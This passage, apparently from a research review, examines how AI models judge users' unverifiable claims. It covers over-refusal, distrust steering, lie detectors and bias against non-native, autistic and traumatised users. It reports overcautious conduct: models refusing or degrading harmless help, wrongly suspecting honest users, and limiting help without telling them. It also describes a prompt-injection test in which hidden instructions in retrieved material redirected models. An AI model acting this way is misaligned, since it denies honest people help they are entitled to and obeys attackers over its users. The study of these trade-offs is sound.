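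A user's earlier requests made no difference to how the suspicious model judged ambiguous ones. In some tests, the researchers showed the models five earlier requests from the same fictional user. For example, an instructor with a good history might have asked for a lesson outline to help students at different levels, while one with an exploitative history might have asked for an outline that gave his class an edge over neighbouring classes. The models trained on better motives judged ambiguous requests to have bad intent 26 to 29 percentage points more often after an exploitative history than after a good one. For the suspicious model the difference was zero, so a good history did not make it less likely to suspect an honest user.

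The suspicious model also described users more harshly. When someone asked whether it was wrong not to help a husband negotiate over a car repair, the original model described the user as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance, while the suspicious model described the user as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Words about manipulation, deception or coercion appeared in 36% of the suspicious model's descriptions of users, compared with 8% or less for the other models.

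This experiment is the most direct evidence of what happens to honest users when a model learns to distrust people, but it did not include lying users. Its malicious requests stated their purpose openly, whereas a liar would usually send a request that looks harmless. A model that judges 78% of harmless-looking requests to be ill-meant would catch many such liars, but it would also wrongly suspect most honest users.

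### Turning down trust inside a model

In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) changed how much models trust users without retraining the models. They had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies to the user's last message. One reply relied on a user's claim that the assistant could not check, and the other completed the same request without relying on that claim. They used these pairs to learn what to add to a model's activations to make it more or less trusting.

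The researchers tested six open models on 176 harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks. The trade-off was clearest in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Trust setting | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.9% | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| One step lower | 61.0% | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| Two steps lower | 70.1% | 13.3% | 1.6 |

The first step seems to change only the threshold, since d′ stays the same. The second step makes the model worse at separating harmful tasks from harmless ones. The d′ values are rough because the model refused so few harmless tasks at the first two settings. Among 10,000 users of whom 100 want something harmful, the first step would stop 16 more of the harmful users and refuse about 150 more harmless ones. The second would stop 9 more harmful users and refuse about 1,090 more harmless ones.

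Making a model more suspicious can worsen its work on harmless tasks even when it doesn't refuse more of them. At the lowest setting, OLMo 3 7B refused harmless tasks about as often as before, but its average score on them fell from 30.3 to 7.2 out of 100. Reasoning before acting reduced the drop in Qwen3.5-9B, whose score on harmless tasks fell by 5.0 points with reasoning and 14.6 without.

Making a model distrust its user can also leave that user more exposed to deception by others. Lasnier and colleagues tested models with an honest user and an attacker who had hidden instructions in material the models retrieved. When they lowered trust only in the user's messages, none of the six models became safer, and Qwen3.5-9B followed the attacker in 21.2% of cases, up from 14.3%. They suggest that a model may rely more on retrieved material when it trusts its user less. Lowering trust in the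 retrieved material as well made all six models safer.

A written warning is a simpler way to make a model suspicious, but it may only partly work. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes tests in which a prompt suggested an answer and named its source. When the source was "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", two models still moved towards the suggested answer by an average of 0.44 in log-odds, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 61%. When the source was a dog, they moved by at least 2, enough to raise it from 50% to 88%. Warnings about lying users may also reduce a model's reliance on what it is told without removing it, although these tests used suggested answers to questions, not people's claims about themselves.

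### Refusals of harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, far more often than they measure false suspicion of lying. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, most of them small and none recent, on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to help plan a website for debate about free speech.

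| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two kinds of error were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). This is compatible with the trade-off in Llama 3.1 70B. Making one model warier usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both measures, so a developer can reduce both kinds of error by making a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

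In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, however, it reported that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model.

The way developers teach a model to refuse also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on different parts of a typical refusal. Those trained only on the reasons for refusing, without a statement such as "I can't help with that", answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that training models to refuse disguised attacks makes them suspicious of any user whose purpose is unclear. This is a hypothesis rather than a measured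 result, but it is compatible with the strong truth bias that many models show when asked to judge statements, because a model can believe what people write and still refuse requests that resemble attacks.

Over-refusal can be far lower than the false-alarm rate of any lie detector based on text. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests in a standard test and responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful ones. Such tests are easier than detecting lies because the harm is usually visible in the request, while a false claim to be a nurse can look the same as a true one. A low over-refusal rate may also come partly from believing people too readily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but also that it accepted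 claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

### People who are given a lie detector

Many companies would pass a detector's verdicts to employees instead of letting the assistant act on them. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied how people use such verdicts. They collected 1,536 true and false statements about weekend plans, and offered the writers £2 if a later reader believed their lie. A classifier trained on these statements was 66.86% accurate. It correctly identified 80.78% of the lies but only 52.94% of the true statements.

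The researchers then asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each. They told the judges that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Judges earned 50p for a correct judgement. Some had no detector, some saw its verdict automatically, and some could buy the verdict for 5p. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and accusation rates.

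| Condition | Judges who accused the writer | Lies caught | Honest writers accused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19.2% | 16% | 23% | 46.5% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30.4% | 37% | 24% | 56.5% |
| Verdict available to buy | 31.8% | 33% | 31% | 50.8% |

When all the judges saw the verdict, they caught more than twice as many lies and accused hardly any more honest writers. Accusations rose by about as much when judges had to buy the verdict, but more of them were against honest writers, and accuracy was no better than chance.

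Only 31% of the people who could buy a verdict from the detector did so. When the detector called a statement a lie, 85% of these buyers accused the writer of lying, compared with 40% of people who saw the verdict without asking for it. The buyers do not seem to have been especially accusatory to begin with. In a fourth condition, the researchers told people who tried to buy a verdict that it was unavailable. These people accused writers 28% of the time, not significantly more than the 21% among people who had not asked for a verdict.

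A company's staff would face a much lower base rate of lying than these judges did. If 100 of 10,000 users lied, this detector would flag 81 liars and 4,659 honest users. If staff followed its accusations as often as the buyers did, they would accuse 69 liars and nearly 4,000 honest people. Staff who knew how few users lie might follow it less often, but von Schenk and colleagues did not vary the base rate.

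### What to do about a doubtful claim

An assistant that doubts a user can accuse them, refuse, ask for more information, help in part or carry on as normal. The comparisons in the table are inferences from the evidence above and from earlier findings about questioning and verification, not results from an experiment that tested all five responses on the same users.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | What it denies a liar |
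|---|---|---|
| Accuse | The help, and the insult of being called a liar | The help, until a new story works |
| Refuse | The help | The same |
| Ask for details or evidence | Time and privacy, or the help itself if the evidence is hard to get | Little, unless someone can check the answer |
| Help in part | Whatever the assistant leaves out | The same parts |
| Carry on | Nothing | Nothing |

An assistant has little reason to accuse a user of lying, because a refusal withholds just as much from a liar. Refusals also differ in severity. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer to a shutdown, in which the model scolds the user, turns down even safe related requests or ends the conversation. When an assistant wrongly refuses a request, the user loses much less if the assistant still offers a safe alternative.

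Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on ambiguous requests and found that general answers about the risky subject were often still unsafe, because even without instructions they could reveal useful weak points or mechanisms. Partial help was unsafe much less often when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail. If a shop worker who claims to be a nurse asks about sedative doses, for example, the assistant could help her check a patient's written prescription instead of discussing overdoses in general terms. Honest users may lose little from this. When models stayed safe on both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a task, their answers to the ambiguous one were only 0.04 less useful on a scale from 0 to 1. But small changes in wording often changed how models handled ambiguous requests, so a persistent liar might still get the full answer by rephrasing.

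Some products give partial help by switching models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate classifiers to pass requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both justified triggers and mistakes. A biologist whose legitimate question was caught still got an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch.

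If a model limits its help without telling the user, a liar will find it harder to work out which story succeeds, but an honest user may not realise that the help is worse, and so may not know to appeal or look elsewhere. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Fable 5's documentation about measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests to develop advanced language models, and links to a post headed "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know".

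An assistant can also keep helping without relying on the doubtful claim, as in the less trusting replies that Lasnier and colleagues used. If a man says his headphones arrived with a broken hinge, a retailer's assistant can explain how the warranty treats defects and accidental damage, arrange the return and leave the decision to whoever inspects them. An honest customer has to wait for the inspection, but a liar gets money only if the inspection fails to show what happened.

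Because liars are rare, the 74.4% detector flags 34 honest users for every liar. Acting on its flags is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping one liar is more than 34 times the harm to each honest user flagged. Suppose all 10,000 users are customers claiming £60 refunds. Refusing everyone the detector flags would save the retailer about £4,500 on false claims, but honest customers would lose about £152,000. If the assistant instead asked flagged customers for the headphones' usage log, and this took £1 worth of each honest customer's time, the total cost to honest customers would be £2,534. The request would save more than that if the logs exposed at least 43 of the 74 flagged liars.

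However, a retailer might not count its customers' losses. It pays for every false claim it accepts, while honest customers bear most of the losses from claims it wrongly refuses, so it may prefer a more suspicious assistant than this calculation justifies.

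## Which honest users are mistaken for liars

False suspicion may harm some honest users more than others. Lie detectors, human or automated, react to features such as missing detail or a story that changes, and some honest people show these features more often than others. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people judging other people. The evidence on language models comes mainly from tests of whether they refuse more requests, or give worse answers, when the description of the user changes.

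### People speaking a second language

Someone writing in a second language has to search for words as well as facts. If this leaves them less attention for detail, their honest account could be short and simple, as cognitive load theory predicts lies will be.

Dando, Taylor and Sandham (2023) tested this in *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* with 136 young adults in Britain. Of these, 48 spoke only English and 88 were Indian students whose first language was Hindi. The truth-tellers had spent about 15 minutes in a café with a member of the research team. The liars had forged a signature and taken £5 from a wallet, then had ten minutes to invent a café visit. About half the Indian students answered questions in English and the rest in Hindi. Ten British coders who spoke only English counted the details in the transcripts, reading the Hindi interviews in translation, and rated each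 account's plausibility from 1 to 7.

| Interview | Details, honest | Details, lying | Plausibility, honest | Plausibility, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, in English | 63.0 | 26.8 | 5.22 | 2.92 |
| Indian, in Hindi | 71.4 | 23.7 | 4.35 | 3.82 |
| Indian, in English | 66.5 | 22.8 | 3.90 | 3.09 |

The honest Indian students gave at least as many details as the honest British participants, even in English. They also mentioned about as many complications and slightly more checkable sources. Velutharambath and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that speaking a second language makes honest accounts simpler, but its results suggest otherwise.

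The coders nevertheless found the honest Indian students less believable. Suppose a detector classed every account with a plausibility rating below 4.07, halfway between the British averages for truths and lies, as a lie. Under the bell-curve model, it would wrongly flag 11% of the honest British speakers, 41% of the honest Indian students who spoke Hindi and 56% of those who spoke English.

Speaking English can't be the whole cause, because the students who spoke Hindi also got lower ratings. The coders may have had a British idea of what a believable account sounds like, and Dando and colleagues suggest that judges from the speaker's own culture might rate these accounts differently. One interviewer questioned all the British participants and another questioned all the Indian ones, so the interviewers may also have contributed to the gap. The participants were postgraduates who rated their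 own English highly, and people who struggle more with the language might well leave out details.

*Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods* reports that people tend to show a lie bias when judging non-native speakers but not native speakers, possibly because of stereotypes about accents. A typed message has no accent, but a language model can still react to the writing. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated texts by non-native writers lower than texts by native writers, even without being told who wrote them. Japanese readers did the same, somewhat more strongly, and both the models and the readers penalised non-native writers most on fluency. The ratings did not cover honesty, so they don't show whether models distrust non-native writing.

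### People with other habits of storytelling

A cue that suggests lying in one culture can suggest honesty in another. For *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (2017), Taylor, Larner and colleagues recruited 320 people through community and religious centres in North West England, 80 each from Black African, South Asian, White European and White British groups. All but the White British participants had immigrated to the UK. Each person wrote one true and one false account in English, about either an experience or an opinion, and expected £5 for themselves and £5 for their centre if a partner believed the false one.

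When lying about experiences, White British people shifted away from "I" and towards words for other people, compared with the other groups, while Black African people shifted the opposite way. Lies towards the White British end of the range also had fewer details of what things looked or felt like and more about relationships, and this pattern reversed towards the Black African end.

Taylor and colleagues explain this by what liars want to protect. Liars from cultures that value independence may leave themselves out of a false story, while liars from cultures that put the group first may leave out family and friends. A detector that treats a lack of "I" and sensory detail as suspicious would then tend to rate some African writers' true accounts as more suspicious than their lies.

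The differences were small, though. The correlations between cultural group and these shifts ranged from 0.15 to 0.25 in size, so group explained only about 2% to 6% of the variation. Lies about opinions did not show these differences between groups. The use of emotional words changed in much the same way in every group. True accounts were longer than false ones (157 words against 139), and this gap did not differ significantly between groups. The four categories are also very broad. The Black African group, for example, included people from Ghana, Eritrea and Zimbabwe.

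In the experiment by Dando and colleagues, liars gave fewer details than truth-tellers in every cultural group. The total amount of detail may therefore be a more consistent cue across cultures than the kind of detail or the choice of pronouns. But a detector using this cue would still need a threshold for how little detail suggests lying, and the best threshold may differ between groups. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite research in which classifiers did better on texts from the culture they were trained on than on texts from other cultures. A retailer's detector trained on British customers' complaints may therefore not work equally well on complaints from other customers.

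### Autistic adults

Observers may also distrust people whose manner they find unusual. Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults answering questions about an envelope containing $20. Nobody had taken the money, and the researchers had told everyone to answer truthfully. Then 713 online volunteers each watched one interview and rated how deceptive the person seemed, on a scale from 2 to 12. The autistic speakers scored 0.86 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.33).

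The researchers expected behaviours such as avoiding eye contact to explain the gap, but none of the five they measured differed significantly between the two groups or accounted for the higher ratings. Trainee psychologists who watched the videos without knowing who was autistic noticed a difference in overall manner, but this did not significantly explain the deception ratings either. The non-autistic speakers were all university students and the autistic ones came from other sources, so autism may not be the only difference between the groups.

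An earlier study by Maras, Crane and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues discuss, found that mock jurors considered autistic witnesses as credible as other witnesses. Those witnesses described a first-aid incident and had no obvious reason to lie, whereas people in the envelope study answered questions about a possible theft. Autistic people may therefore face more suspicion when the listener already has a reason to suspect someone. A customer asking for a refund is in a situation closer to the envelope study.

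Many of the volunteers' reasons for suspicion would not appear in a chat, such as eye contact, which 28% mentioned, and body movements, which 15% mentioned. But models can misread written style too. Miah and colleagues found that language models often took strong emotion as a sign of honesty and associated justifications with lying. When judging people's descriptions of an acquaintance, Google's Gemma 2 cited a justification by the speaker as a reason for its verdict eight times. It called the speaker a liar each time, but three of the eight were honest. An honest person who writes with little emotion or explains every decision at length could also arouse suspicion. The study included no information on whether speakers were autistic.

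### People whose accounts change after trauma

Some honest people can't tell a story the same way twice. For *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (2002), Herlihy, Scragg and Turner interviewed 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees twice, three to 32 weeks apart. The refugees had come to Britain under a United Nations programme and had not needed to describe their experiences to get permission to stay, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. In each interview, they answered the same 15 questions about one traumatic event and one other event.

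All 39 refugees' accounts differed between interviews. They averaged 32 discrepancies, including new information, for every 100 pieces of information in the first interview (95% confidence interval 28 to 36). One man first said that the military police had "slapped around" his group and later said that they had "badly beaten" them. Discrepancies were more common in details that the refugees considered peripheral.

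Among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, longer gaps between interviews went with more discrepancies (r = 0.70), but this was not true of those with milder symptoms. Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted this result and warn that it could be due to chance. The Bosnians were also older on average than the Kosovans and waited 159 days between interviews rather than 29, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from other differences. The study shows that discrepancies are common in honest accounts, but because it had no liars to compare with, it can't show whether a discrepancy makes a lie more likely.

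*Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on legal decisions, reports that looking for contradictions was the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board in a 2005 study. The review also reports that asylum seekers with post-traumatic stress disorder and depression tend to remember the past in general terms instead of as specific events, so their true accounts may contain little of the detail that officials expect.

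Honest people may also disclose the most important part of their account late. *Refugee blues* describes research in which people with a history of sexual violence found it harder to disclose personal information in interviews with Britain's Home Office. If a legal charity's assistant helped an asylum seeker draft a statement over several months and remembered their earlier conversations, it could notice every detail she added and might take the additions as signs that she was still inventing her story.

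### One honest message under two theories

The theory that a detector follows can decide whether it believes an honest person. Suppose someone really did steal a traveller's suitcase, and she writes to her insurer's assistant in her second language:

"Someone took my suitcase in the station. I closed my eyes on the bench and after it was not there. I went first to the wrong office, then the right one was closed. Maybe it was afternoon. I was alone."

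| What she writes | Looking for details and complications | Looking for verifiable details |
|---|---|---|
| She went to the wrong office and found the right one closed | Two complications, which suggest honesty | No name or receipt to show that she went |
| "Maybe it was afternoon" | Slightly vague | No time to compare with camera footage |
| "I was alone" | Irrelevant | No witness |
| Likely verdict | Truth | Lie |

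Research on how liars speak supports both readings of the same message. In the experiment by Markowitz and Levine, models likewise classified fewer statements as truthful when prompted with the verifiability approach than with details and complications. Adding passages from the research literature on verifiability made them classify even more statements as lies in four of the five collections. The traveller cannot know which theory, if any, the insurer has put in the assistant's instructions.

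Under the second reading, the assistant could usefully ask which train she was waiting for. She may remember the destination, and the timetable would then give an approximate time.

### Different answers for different users

Researchers can check whether a model treats people unequally by sending it the same request with different information about the user. In 2024, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* reported that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity, and with the American football team they supported. The model refused requests for censored information more often when the user was a woman. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that several models gave worse answers to users with less education or weaker English, and the worst answers to users with both. Claude also withheld information from less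 educated users more often.

Those models are obsolete, and later audits give mixed results.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave models tasks with no information about the user, with a short biography, or with a biography that mentioned a mental health condition. Most models refused harmful tasks more often when they had a biography, and refusals rose most consistently when it mentioned the condition. Several models also refused harmless tasks more often. Refusing a user who discloses a condition may be a precaution for their safety rather than a judgment that they are lying, but a user with a harmless request loses the help either way.

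*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tested five models with joke requests that differed only in who was telling the joke and whom it was about. The requests covered 33 identities, in categories such as race, religion, disability and wealth. Swapping the teller and the target could change whether a model refused. Here too, a refusal could reflect worry about the joke's target more than distrust of the user.

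Pain is closer to the problem of lying users, because a patient's report of it is hard to check and people sometimes lie to get strong painkillers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 50 cases in which a name or a direct statement conveyed the patient's race and sex. The models did not reproduce the racial and sex disparities documented in human assessments of pain. Their answers differed on whether to offer an opioid and how much. Each model's answers also changed when reasoning was switched on or off, and these differences were larger than any effect of race or sex. The prompts were short, and the researchers have not yet tested dialect, insurance status or the stigmatising language that real medical notes can contain.

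People rarely announce their race before asking a question, so *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares explicit user profiles with dialect. It also describes the opposite error, a "jailbreak" effect in which a model prioritizes following the instruction over safety and exposes the user to unfiltered, possibly harmful content. An audit that counted only refusals would record this as better treatment.

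Unequal treatment can also be subtler than a refusal. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) audits career advice from GPT-4 and Llama, looking at how confident or cautious the advice sounds when every user gets an answer. An assistant that doubted the headphones man might explain the refund rules correctly but in a colder tone.

### The missing test of lie verdicts

None of these audits asked models whether the user was lying. The Miami recordings of people describing acquaintances would allow a direct test, because the speakers include equal numbers of Black and white men and women. According to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), the collection is partly meant to help researchers study race and gender in deception detection. Markowitz and Levine had language models judge these speakers, as did Miah and colleagues, but neither team's main results separate the verdicts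 by race or sex.

The closest thing to such a test is the small check by Philosophy bear, whose trained classifier wrongly flagged about a quarter of the true statements in every group. That check tested a classifier for one kind of lie, not an assistant asked for its opinion. The collection also has only 80 true statements from Black speakers and 80 from white speakers, so a single set of verdicts would reliably show that one group is wrongly suspected more often only if the gap were about 20 percentage points or more.

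The direction of any bias is hard to guess. *Black and White Lies*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports six studies with 605 participants who judged videos of Black and white people talking about their relationships. White judges called the Black speakers truthful more often than the white speakers, and this tendency was stronger among judges who were more motivated to avoid prejudice. Developers also train models to avoid prejudice, so a model might show a similar pattern, though it might also show the opposite.

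Language models may wrongly call some groups liars more often than others, but so far this is an inference from how people judge speakers and from which requests models refuse. The evidence justifies testing an assistant for this difference before it acts on suspicion, but is too weak to predict how large the difference would be.

### Testing error rates by group

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups, so a company needs to count false suspicions separately for each one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false suspicion rate of 10% from one of 15%, it would need about 700 honest messages from each group. A retailer could take honest messages from claims that an inspection had confirmed, but it seldom knows which customers are autistic or writing in a second language.

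A study could instead take one honest message, change a single feature, such as the grammar or the sender's name, and compare the verdicts. The pain study recommends using several names for each group, measuring how much answers vary by chance, and auditing every version of a system that people use. Changing a name is easy but doesn't reproduce how people from different groups write.

A single audit is also not enough, because its results can be outdated within weeks. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) had models set amounts of money for company founders with different names and backgrounds, and repeated the test about five weeks later. For Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage of founders with an elite background grew by about €34,000 between 14 September and 18 October 2026, although the model's name had not changed. The effect of being a woman also changed significantly. Four other models showed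 no significant change after correction for multiple comparisons.

If a test finds a gap, the company could set a different threshold for each group. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) cites research on faked-voice detectors in which separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap in false alarms by 54% to 75%. Lie detection may be harder to correct. In the example based on the plausibility ratings, giving the Indian students who spoke English their own halfway threshold would cut false suspicion from 56% to 37%, but it would also cut the share of liars caught from 84% to 66%. Honest students in that group would still be suspected at more than three times the British rate, because the ratings separate truths from lies less well for them. Liars could also claim to belong to whichever group had the most lenient threshold.

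### Asking before concluding

Asking about something suspicious can give an honest person a chance to explain it. *Assessing asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented migrants*, a guide for clinicians, advises checking back often with patients and discussing anything in their account that seems inconsistent. It warns that retelling can be distressing and that a full account often takes more than one session. In *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, clinicians reported that repeating and redirecting questions sometimes helped people piece together a more complete account. One 75-year-old woman had compressed several years of events into a few months. These are clinicians' observations, with no comparison to people who got no such help.

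If an asylum seeker gives two different dates for the same event, an assistant could show her both and ask which is right, or whether she is unsure. It should accept "I don't know", because pressing for an exact date may lead honest people to guess and contradict themselves again.

Context can also reduce suspicion. Lim and colleagues asked the volunteers to rate each speaker again, this time assuming the person was autistic. The difference between the two groups fell from 0.86 to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. But this remedy requires people to disclose a diagnosis to a stranger or a company, and the experiments with mental health disclosures suggest that some models would then refuse more requests. Developers could instead instruct an assistant to treat flat or unusual writing as poor evidence of lying. That might just make the assistant accept everyone's claims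 more readily, so developers would have to test it on liars too.

### A route of appeal

Appeals matter most when testing has failed to prevent an error, but there is little evidence on how well they would work for these groups. Users can't appeal if the assistant limits its help without telling them, and appeals that require a persuasive letter would favour fluent writers, who may already have been less likely to arouse suspicion.

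An appeal can even add to the evidence against traumatised people. Herlihy and colleagues point out that months or years may pass between an asylum seeker's first interview and an appeal hearing. If people with severe post-traumatic stress give more discrepant accounts after longer delays, they will seem less credible the longer they wait. A reviewer who looks for a medical report or a witness will treat them more fairly than one who compares their new account with the old one.
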